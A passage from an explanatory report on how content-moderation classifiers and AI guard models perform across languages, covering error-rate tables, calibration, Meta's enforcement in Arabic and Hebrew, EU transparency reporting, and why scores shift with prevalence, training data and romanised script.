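| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
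| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
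| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

No system kept both error rates below 20% in any language.

The researchers then tested whether sharing a single threshold determines which kind of error each language gets. If scores run high in some languages and low in others but the threshold is the same, one error rate should fall across languages as the other rises. The researchers call this coupling and measure it with a rank correlation, which is −1 when ranking the languages by each error rate gives exactly opposite orders and +1 when it gives the same order.

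The correlation was −0.73 for the toxicity classifier, which tends to score harmless sentences low in French and high in Portuguese. It was −0.91 for the keyword list, where the setting was how many of a language's words the list covered.

Coupling suggests that separate thresholds would even out the errors across languages, but the system could still be poor at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. A system that flagged sentences at random would flag the same share of both, so its false positive rate and miss rate would add up to 100%. The two rates add up to between 76% (Dutch) and 96% (French) for the classifier, and between 95% and 114% for the keyword list.

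### PolyGuard in Arabic

PolyGuard's errors show no such trade-off across languages. The correlation was 0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eleven languages. PolyGuard had its highest false positive rate, 69%, in Arabic, where it also missed 16% of hateful sentences, almost three times the rate in any other language except Hindi. No Arabic threshold can bring both error rates down to their English levels, because the model ranks Arabic sentences much less accurately than English ones.

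The next table shows this ranking as AUC for six of the languages. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences they labelled correctly. For yes-or-no judgements, balanced accuracy equals AUC, so the columns are comparable.

| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
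|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The two larger guard models did better than the small one in nine languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They improved little or not at all in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages was wider for the larger models. Native speakers could tell the toxic sentences from the non-toxic ones in Arabic and Hindi, so the sentences are not the main problem.

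In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system performed reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the human baseline was low because the annotators called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The English baseline is unusually high because the makers of the English test kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the intended label.

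### A low false positive rate can hide a failure

All three guard models wrongly flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi. An evaluator needs both error rates, because someone who counted only wrongly flagged messages would conclude that Hindi speakers get the best treatment.

The keyword list had the most extreme result, with a false positive rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%. It matched nothing because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, while the test sentences are in Latin letters, which many people use to write Hindi online.

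Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi sentences and 23% of the hateful ones, so it did barely better than random flagging. The toxicity classifier flagged 81% of the same hateful sentences, and Sabadin and colleagues take this as evidence that romanised Hindi is not inherently unreadable for such systems. But the classifier also flagged 58% of the harmless sentences, so much of its success came from flagging more sentences overall.

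### How much of the gap is chance?

Comparing the best-served language with the worst-served one exaggerates the difference, because the two extremes are partly the result of luck. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts in each of ten languages, and an evaluator tests 100 texts per language. The measured rate in each language has a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Among ten measurements that vary only by chance, the highest exceeds the lowest by about 3.1 standard errors on average. The evaluator should therefore expect a gap of about 9 points even though the system serves every language equally. In simulations, Sabadin and colleagues got 9.2 points. With 400 texts per language the expected gap was 4.6 points, and with twenty languages of 100 texts each it was 11.1.

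The usual confidence intervals for such a gap, computed by resampling the data many times, also failed in the simulations. The 95% intervals contained the true gap only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points, and never when it was zero.

They recommend a permutation test instead. The evaluator shuffles the results among the languages many times and measures the gap each time, which shows how large a gap to expect when language makes no difference. Many test sentences share a template and differ by only one word, so the researchers shuffled whole templates. The table compares the observed gaps with those expected by chance, in percentage points.

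| System | False positives: observed gap | Expected by chance | Misses: observed gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (without Hindi) | 9.9 | 11.6 | 34.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

The two larger guard models flag too many harmless sentences in every language, and the differences between languages in these false positives are no larger than chance would produce. The differences in misses are much larger, even without Hindi, so the protection these models give varies greatly by language.

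This weakens the paper's claim that PolyGuard over-flags Arabic more than any other language and also protects it unusually badly. The poor protection is well supported, but Arabic may have the highest false positive rate only by chance.

Detecting differences between languages requires large test sets. If a classifier's error rate is 10% in one language, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 10 points higher in another, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. The evaluator needs that many harmful texts and that many harmless ones, and these figures assume that the cases are independent. The hateful sentences in this study came from only about 20 templates per language, and the small number of templates limits the study's precision more than the number of sentences does.

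The test's sentences are also short and artificial, and the versions in different languages match in purpose but are not translations, so some may be harder than others. The test covers eleven languages but none with very little training data, for which the gaps could be larger. Qwen3Guard, like PolyGuard, is a tool for screening chatbot conversations, not for moderating hate speech. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour, and the paper argues for that approach. They didn't test a Tuteliq product, and they published their code and the results for every sentence, so others can check the figures.

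### What developers report by language

Developers mostly report F1, which doesn't show whether a threshold lets too much harmful text through or flags too much harmless text. A guard model has an F1 of 80% if it misses a third of harmful texts and never flags a harmless one, but also if it catches every harmful text and is wrong about a third of the texts it flags.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares its model with others on several safety tests, giving an F1 score for English and a multilingual average. Each cell below shows the English score first.

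| System | RTP-LX (toxic prompts) | OpenAI's moderation test set | MultiJail (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 91 / 83 | 74 / 70 | 94 / 86 |
| Perspective API | 97 / 82 | 69 / 64 | 54 / 45 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 88 / 74 | 74 / 68 | 83 / 67 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49 / 45 | 79 / 74 | 80 / 78 |
| DuoGuard | 92 / 50 | 71 / 49 | 89 / 42 |

All five systems did worse outside English on all three tests, but the size of the drop varied widely between systems. On MultiJail, Llama Guard 3 dropped 2 points and DuoGuard dropped 47.

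An average over many languages can hide a failure in one of them. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on Arabic and Hindi but give no separate F1 score for either. They do report the share of unsafe texts it caught in a few single-language datasets. It missed 16% of unsafe texts in Portuguese, 35% in Ukrainian and 54% in Thai. These texts come from different sources, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable, and the paper gives no false positive rates for them.

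The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 for ten individual languages on RTP-LX, plus an average for 30 others. Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode the system treats "controversial" as unsafe, and in loose mode it treats it as safe, so the two modes work like a low and a high threshold. These are the results for the 8B version:

| Language | F1, strict mode | F1, loose mode | Drop (points) |
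|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 11.5 |
| Indonesian | 75.3 | 54.9 | 20.4 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| 30 other languages (average) | 83.9 | 43.9 | 40.0 |

The model's F1 is almost as high in Arabic as in English in strict mode, but 31 points lower in loose mode. Switching from strict to loose can only remove flags, so F1 can fall only if the model catches less of the harm. Harmful Arabic prompts must therefore fall into the "controversial" band much more often than harmful English ones. An operator who chose loose mode to reduce false alarms in English would lose far more protection in Arabic.

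The labelling problems in RTP-LX described earlier can't easily explain this result, because the texts and labels are the same in both modes. The result also fits the findings of Sabadin and colleagues, who counted only "unsafe" as a flag and found that the 8B model missed 63% of the hateful Arabic sentences. In strict mode, however, the 0.6B version flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in their test in ten of the eleven languages.

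The choice of mode matters less for chatbot replies. On a test of replies, the 8B model's F1 differed between modes by at most two points in every language listed. The Qwen Team calculates its headline averages with whichever mode scored better on each test. An operator would need labelled texts to make that choice.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that judge texts against a policy the operator writes. The only results it separates by language are for exam questions. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. According to the report, these results don't directly assess how well the models classify content. It gives classification F1 scores on two moderation datasets, but doesn't separate them by language. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a more recent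 guard model, also gives F1 scores, but separates them by language.

### Calibration of guard models

An operator who sets a threshold on a guard model's score needs to know how reliable that score is as a probability, which F1 doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues measured this reliability, called calibration, in nine guard models on twelve test sets. Averaged over test sets, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14% to 29% on users' prompts and from 11% to 28% on chatbot replies. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor.

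The models were mostly overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. For such a model, moving a blocking threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 changes few decisions, because few scores lie in between. To correct a language's error rates, an operator may have to choose between thresholds such as 0.97 and 0.99, where small errors in the scores matter a lot.

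The scores can also depend heavily on a single word. Llama Guard assigned a 76% probability of being safe to a message containing only a space, but 18% to one containing only the word "unsafe".

Liu and colleagues did not break down their main results by language, but calibration varied widely even within English. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 8% on one set of English prompts and 33% on another, so a fair comparison of ECE between languages needs the same items in each.

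The researchers asked developers to publish calibration results with new guard models. The later reports on PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard contain none, and the Qwen Team compares languages by F1. Du and colleagues have since measured confidence on safety questions in several languages, but in decision models, not guard models.

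## What have platforms and regulators found when they looked language by language?

Platforms and regulators have found large differences between languages, but their figures show more about harmless posts removed by mistake than about harmful posts missed. A Meta-commissioned review found that the company removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. On Facebook, the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The European Union now requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures for each official language, but at most four of the eight biggest social networks did so in the first reports to use a common format.

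### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, called for an independent investigation. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility).

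BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had over-enforced its rules in Arabic and under-enforced them in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also thought the Arabic classifier probably made more mistakes in the Palestinian dialect than in others. The Oversight Board's December 2023 decision *Al-Shifa Hospital* quotes BSR's conclusion that there were "various instances of unintentional bias" affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

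A new threshold couldn't fix the Hebrew half of this problem, because Meta had no Hebrew classifier to apply it to. Without a classifier, automated detection in a language produces no false positives but misses every violation. Meta agreed to carry out most of BSR's recommendations at least in part, and built a Hebrew classifier. In December 2023 the Board was still urging Meta to fulfill its commitments.

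### The thresholds Meta lowered in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, users posted far more violent and graphic content than usual. Meta responded by lowering the score at which its classifier removed such posts. The lower threshold applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, but not to Arabic posts from elsewhere, such as Paris.

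The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 on a separate change to the filter that hides hostile comments on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment when the filter put the probability that it was hostile at 80% or more. The company lowered this threshold to 40% for a large part of the Middle East, including Israel, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. This change also depended on where a comment came from, not on its language. Language probably matters more for this filter, which analyzes comments, than for a classifier of graphic images.

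Lowering a threshold doesn't necessarily mean acting on weaker evidence. When harmful posts become more common, the same score corresponds to a higher chance of harm. Suppose 1% of posts normally break a rule, the scores are calibrated for that level, and the share then jumps to 5%. The odds that a post scored 0.4 breaks the rule become

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 3.5

That is a probability of about 78%, so a threshold of 0.4 during the surge would require about as much evidence as 0.8 did before it. A post scored 0.25 would have a probability of about 63%.

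This calculation assumes that harmless posts score as low as they did before. In a war they may score higher, because people also share graphic footage to document or condemn the violence. The Board's case concerned one such post, a video that an Instagram user shared in the second week of November. It seemed to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa Hospital, with injured or lifeless people, including children. The caption condemned the attack in Arabic and English.

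Meta's systems automatically removed the video, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen. The company said it couldn't determine whether the video showed internal organs, which its policy bans. It also said the post should have stayed up with a warning either way, because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

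The Board wrote that the lower threshold may have made the mistake more likely. But if the classifiers were highly confident, the old threshold might have removed the video too, and the main fault may have been that the system ignored the caption. The Board said Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to add a warning screen, instead of removing a video, when the user was condemning the violence. It gave no figures for how many more posts the lower threshold removed, or how many of them were harmless, so the case doesn't show whether the change did more good than harm.

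Meta described the change as temporary, but by December 11, 2023, it had not restored the old thresholds. The company had tried to limit the damage from mistakes by not counting some automated removals as "strikes" against users' accounts. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but found this safeguard insufficient to protect people sharing evidence of possible war crimes.

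### What European law requires

The Board has also asked Meta to publish how often human reviewers reverse its automated removals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation (Article 15(1)(e)). The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official language (Article 42(2)(c)).

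The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each classifier or other moderation system, and to explain how they calculated them. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. Recall is the share of harmful items that the system catches, or 100% minus the miss rate.

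The regulation also explains how to assign a language to a post. If a video has German speech and English subtitles, it counts as German when the speech breaks the rules, as English when the subtitles do, and as both when both do. If only the images break the rules, the video doesn't count towards any language.

These rules leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge a threshold. They cover the EU's 24 official languages, so they don't require figures for Arabic or Hindi, the two languages in which Sabadin and colleagues found that guard models missed the most hate. They require a qualitative description of a system's settings, but not the thresholds themselves.

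The law also doesn't specify what evidence platforms must use for their accuracy figures, as three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. A platform can have experts review a random sample of its decisions, or it can count as accurate every removal that nobody successfully appeals. Under the second method, a platform could improve its score by rejecting more appeals.

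Platforms published their first reports in the common format in February 2026 and a second round in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

### Facebook's reversals in 24 languages

Meta had published figures by language before the common format took effect. For Facebook posts that automated systems acted on between January and June 2025, Meta (2025) reported the percentage that it had restored by the end of July:

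| Language | Restored | Language | Restored | Language | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | French | 15.7% | Greek | 9.1% |
| Italian | 23.1% | Hungarian | 14.3% | Lithuanian | 8.0% |
| Spanish | 20.6% | Finnish | 13.3% | Bulgarian | 6.9% |
| Dutch | 20.3% | English | 10.7% | Croatian | 6.8% |
| German | 18.5% | Latvian | 10.2% | Estonian | 6.4% |
| Czech | 16.6% | Slovak | 9.8% | Irish | 6.3% |
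| Portuguese | 16.5% | Polish | 9.7% | Romanian | 6.0% |
| Danish | 16.2% | Swedish | 9.7% | Slovenian | 5.9% |

English is in the middle. Several of the lowest rates are in languages with few speakers, where a classifier would have had less text to learn from.

Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator, because some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored. These figures therefore don't show that Facebook's systems make four times as many mistakes in Maltese as in Slovenian. Suppose 25% of removals are mistakes in each of two languages. If Meta restores 80% of the wrongly removed posts in one language and 24% in the other, the published rates are 20% and 6%. The gap could arise because speakers of the second language appeal less often, or because Meta rejects more of their valid appeals.

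The rates also depend on which rules people break in each language. Across the EU, Facebook users contested 396,344 removals for nudity and sexual activity in the same period, and Meta restored about 55% as many posts. For hateful conduct, the figure was about 12%. If nudity makes up more of the removals in Italian than in Polish, Italian could have a higher reversal rate even if the systems work equally well in both languages. The figures also cover tools that match known images or limit how fast an account can post, so they don't measure classifiers alone.

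Meta's overall reversal rate was 4.1%, lower than the rate in any of the 24 languages. An average can't be lower than every number that goes into it, so the two sets of figures must cover different things. The overall rate includes Instagram, while the language rates cover only ordinary Facebook posts, not advertisements. The overall rate alone would make reversals seem much rarer than they were for Facebook posts in any of the 24 languages.

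### What appeals can prove

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show what share of all removals were mistakes, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those whose posts a platform removes. Some users don't know they can appeal, and others don't bother. But the number of successful appeals sets a minimum for the number of mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues turn this minimum into a test. Let *D* be the number of automated removals, *R* the number that the platform reversed, and ε the largest plausible share of those reversals that did not correct a real mistake. Then

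share of removals that were mistakes ≥ (1 − ε) × R / D

In their example, a platform makes one million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. If it had promised that at most 3% of removals would be mistakes, it broke that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were unwarranted. This conclusion holds no matter how few people appealed, but it requires that the reversals come from those same one million removals and that reviewers applied the same rules to the same evidence as the original system.

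To apply the test to Facebook's figures, suppose Meta had promised that at least 90% of its automated removals in each language would be correct. In Maltese it restored 24.7% of the removed posts, so it would have broken the promise unless about 60% of those restorations were unwarranted. In Slovenian it restored 5.9%, which is below the 10% limit on mistakes, but it could still have broken the promise because there could be many more mistakes that it never reversed.

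Meta rejected the user's appeal over the Al-Shifa video, so without the Board the removal would have looked correct in the company's records. If the same classifier decides both the removal and the appeal, the mistakes it tends to make in a language can go uncounted.

The test also needs the platform to announce a target in advance, which the Digital Services Act doesn't require. There would be plenty of data, since platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in the EU in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026).

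### The first reports in a common format

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first common-format reports from the eight largest social networks in the EU, which covered July to December 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages, while X gave them for seven. The study lists LinkedIn in one place as reporting on 22 languages and in another as reporting by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

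Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts, so it used figures by country instead. But a figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, and a figure for Germany includes posts in Turkish and Arabic. If a classifier works well in German and badly in Arabic, the figure for Germany could still look good.

The table shows the overall figures the platforms reported. The last column gives the share of test items that broke the rules, inferred from those figures.

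| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
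| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The implied share is the overall error rate divided by the number of mistakes per rule-breaking item:

share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

No share fits Snapchat's figures, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than the accuracy it reports. The three figures therefore can't all describe the same set of items. They may be averages over countries or classifiers, in which case this calculation wouldn't hold. Other platforms' figures could also be averages, so the implied shares are only a rough guide.

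Even so, the platforms seem to have measured very different things. Real posts rarely break the rules, so TikTok's implied share of rule-breaking items, 96%, suggests that it mostly tested items that its systems or users had already flagged. Its 94% recall on those items is weak evidence of how well it catches harmful posts that nobody flagged. YouTube's implied share is closer to what one would expect in ordinary traffic. Its recall is almost zero, but its accuracy is still 98.9% because nearly all the items were harmless. Trujillo and colleagues note that YouTube's recall for advertisements was 99.96%, and question whether the two recall figures are comparable.

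Facebook's precision figure in the EU report is 96%, while Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the platform's global enforcement precision at around 91% at the end of June 2026. The two figures cover different places and periods, and may count different kinds of action.

### Missed harm

The regulation requires accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Reviewers can measure precision on this content by checking whether each removal was correct. But recall can't be measured from removed posts alone, because a platform that looks only at those finds no missed posts, and its recall is always 100%. It also has to look for harmful posts among those it left up.

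A classifier can therefore have a high accuracy figure for removed posts and still miss most of the harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 posts in a language contain threats, and a classifier removes 100 of them along with two harmless posts. About 98% of its removals are correct, but it has missed 90% of the threats. Raising the threshold for that language would probably increase the first figure while letting more threats through.

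Reports from users can put a limit on recall. If a platform leaves a post up and later removes it after a user reports it, the classifier missed that post. In another example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes one million posts automatically and another 140,000 after such reports. Even if every automated removal was correct, recall is at most

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 140,000) ≈ 87.7%

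The platform could calculate this limit for each language if it counted every correct removal in that language, whichever system made it. The limit depends on user reports, so in a language whose speakers rarely report posts, it would stay close to 100% even if the classifier missed most of the harm.

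## Why do scores shift from one language to another?

Scores shift mainly because the language model inside a classifier learned less about some languages, and some ways of writing them, than about English. They also shift for reasons outside the model, because harmful text is more common in some languages than in others and people in different places disagree about what is toxic. Flawed test sets can also make a shift look larger or smaller than it is. A new threshold can correct a shift that moves the scores of all texts in a language by a similar amount, but not one that changes how those texts rank.

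### Prevalence

A change in prevalence leaves every score where it was but changes what the score means. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are the product of two factors:

odds of harm = [P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

The first factor is the evidence in the text, and only the second depends on how common harm is. If a score *r* is calibrated at prevalence *p*, the correct probability *r′* at prevalence *q* therefore follows from multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two prevalence odds:

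r′ / (1 − r′) = r / (1 − r) × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A drop in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplies those odds by (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90), or 0.184. The new odds are 4 × 0.184 = 0.73, which is a probability of 0.42.

To restore the original certainty, the operator divides the odds by the ratio instead. This gives 4 / 0.184 = 21.8, so the threshold must rise from 0.8 to about 0.96. The higher threshold also lets more harmful texts through.

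Among the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues audited, hate made up 0.19% of those in English, 0.60% of those in French and 0.11% of those in Portuguese. At these rates, if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of hate in English, it means about a 93% chance in French and 70% in Portuguese. To act at the same 80% chance in all three languages, an operator would need thresholds of 0.8 for English, 0.56 for French and 0.87 for Portuguese.

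The correction can be no more accurate than the estimate of prevalence. The Portuguese estimate is based on 32 hateful tweets, so the true prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.15%. Even if the English estimate is exact, that range puts the Portuguese threshold between roughly 0.83 and 0.91.

The correction also assumes that harmful texts get the same spread of scores in both languages, and that harmless texts do too. The failures on parallel items, where prevalence is the same in every language, show that this assumption is often wrong.

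### Training exposure

Developers pretrain a multilingual model on a large collection of text in many languages, then tune it for a particular task, often with English examples. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) tuned two such models on English and measured their expected calibration error (ECE) in other languages. On XNLI, the inference test, the model XLM-R had an ECE of 7% in English, 13% on average in the other languages and 19% in Swahili.

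They then compared each language's ECE with three properties of the language. The table gives the correlations for XLM-R. A value near −1 means the error falls steadily as the property increases.

| Test | Amount of pretraining text | Grammatical similarity to English | Word pieces shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (inference) | −0.80 | −0.88 | −0.85 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | −0.85 | −0.73 | −0.62 |
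| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | −0.48 | −0.93 | −0.92 |
| MARC (product reviews) | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.27 |

Word pieces are the fragments a model splits text into. The correlations are weakest on MARC, which covers only six languages, all with plenty of text. None of the four tests is about safety.

These correlations can't separate the three properties, because the properties tend to occur together. Spanish has a lot of text on the web, grammar close to English and many shared word pieces, while Swahili has little of any of these. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) reports an ECE, averaged over five models, of 7% in English, 14% in both Spanish and Chinese, and 21% in Hindi. Chinese shares little grammar or vocabulary with English, so its match with Spanish hints that the amount of text matters more than resemblance to English, though Chinese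 is only one language.

Du and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compared models built on different base models, the general-purpose models that developers start from. Across their 325 combinations of model and language, the language accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy loss, the base model for 34%, and differences between models with the same base for only 3%. Most of the base model's share came from particular bases being weak in particular languages.

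The accuracy gap between Tamil and English existed before any tuning. Untuned Qwen3.8 was 21.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while untuned Gemma 4 lost only 3.9 points. The decision models that one developer built on them lost 15.0 and 3.0 points, respectively. An operator choosing a classifier for Tamil speakers can therefore learn more from the base model's Tamil results than from the classifier's English results.

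Tuning had more influence on whether confidence fell along with accuracy than on how much accuracy fell. Differences between models with the same base accounted for 22% of the variation in how much overconfidence grew, but only 3% of the variation in accuracy loss. Before tuning, Gemma 4 was 2.8 points less accurate outside English but 0.2 points more confident. Tuning made its confidence follow its accuracy more closely, even when all the examples were in English.

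Du and colleagues also tested the effect of exposure by changing the training data. Qwen3.8 lost 19.6 points in Tamil when tuned on 24,000 English items. Replacing 2,000 of those items with Tamil ones reduced the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. Gemma 4, which had lost little to begin with, didn't improve. A lack of Tamil examples thus causes part of Qwen3.8's loss. The rest probably comes from pretraining, but the researchers didn't measure how much Tamil text each base model was trained on.

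Tuning doesn't usually close the gap between languages. Šuppa and Kopčan compared three decision models with the base models they were tuned from and found that tuning removed about the same share of errors in languages with little web text as in those with a lot. For the model Clef, it removed 33% of errors in the first group and 36% in the second. But tuning can narrow the gap. Two published models built on Qwen3.5 lost an average of 4.6 points in Tamil, while the untuned base lost 16.3.

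A new threshold can correct the overconfidence, but it can't restore the lost accuracy or make the scores rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

### Romanised text

A classifier may know Hindi, Bangla or Tamil words in their usual script but not in Latin letters.

The difficulty starts with the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into word pieces before the model processes it. The Hindi verb "mārnā" (to hit or kill) has one standard spelling in Devanagari, but people may romanise it as "maarna" or "marna". The tokeniser splits each spelling into different pieces, so the model has to learn from its training text that they mean the same thing. "Marna" can also mean "to die", a different verb with its own spelling in Devanagari.

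Tokenisers often split romanised words into more pieces than words in their native script. The tokeniser in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), designed for Indian languages, uses 1.6 pieces per Hindi word in Devanagari and 2.7 in Latin letters. For Tamil, it uses 2.3 pieces per word in Tamil script and 6.0 in Latin letters.

But the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the problem. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), romanising Bangla reduced the number of tokens for Llama 3.1 8B by about two thirds, because its tokeniser handles Bangla script inefficiently. Models still did worse on the romanised text.

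A model can handle romanised text nearly as well as text in the usual script if it has learned from enough of it. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) compared models pretrained entirely on romanised text with models pretrained on the usual scripts. The romanised models scored only 0.5% to 1.3% lower on average, depending on the romanisation method. This again points to exposure, rather than the Latin letters themselves, as the main cause.

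Converting romanised messages back to their native script gives mixed results. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a loss of 5 to 12 points in F1 when models sorted romanised medical messages by urgency. In *Script Gap* (2025), which also tested medical messages, restoring the native script with GPT-4o recovered most of the loss. In *5-Dialects-BN*, conversion by a fixed set of rules recovered almost none of it, possibly because the rules got 14% to 21% of the characters wrong.

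*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on the same 1,351 unsafe prompts written in three forms. The table shows the percentage that each system labelled safe.

| System | Bangla script | Bangla mixed with another language | Romanised Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57 | 60 | 52 |
| PolyGuard | 33 | 35 | 60 |
| IndicGuard | 30 | 32 | 63 |
| Six general language models (average) | 47 | 49 | 63 |

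Romanisation roughly doubled the misses of PolyGuard and IndicGuard but slightly reduced those of Llama Guard 3. Latin letters may also help with Urdu. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models gave more consistent results on romanised Urdu than on Urdu in its usual script, but the two sets of texts were different, so the script may not be the reason.

Kabir and colleagues don't report false positive rates for the guard models, so it's unclear whether romanisation lowered PolyGuard's scores, which a lower threshold could correct, or made it worse at ranking harmful text above harmless text. The second explanation is more likely because PolyGuard's ranking of romanised Hindi is close to random.

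The same researchers trained a small classifier on all three forms, and it missed at most 1% of the unsafe prompts in each. That figure probably overstates how well it works, because 83% of the safe test prompts were product reviews rewritten as customer-support requests, which are easy to tell apart from requests for harm. But its accuracy was also fairly stable, at 89% in Bangla script and 86% in Latin letters, as one would expect if exposure is the main cause.

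### Code-switching

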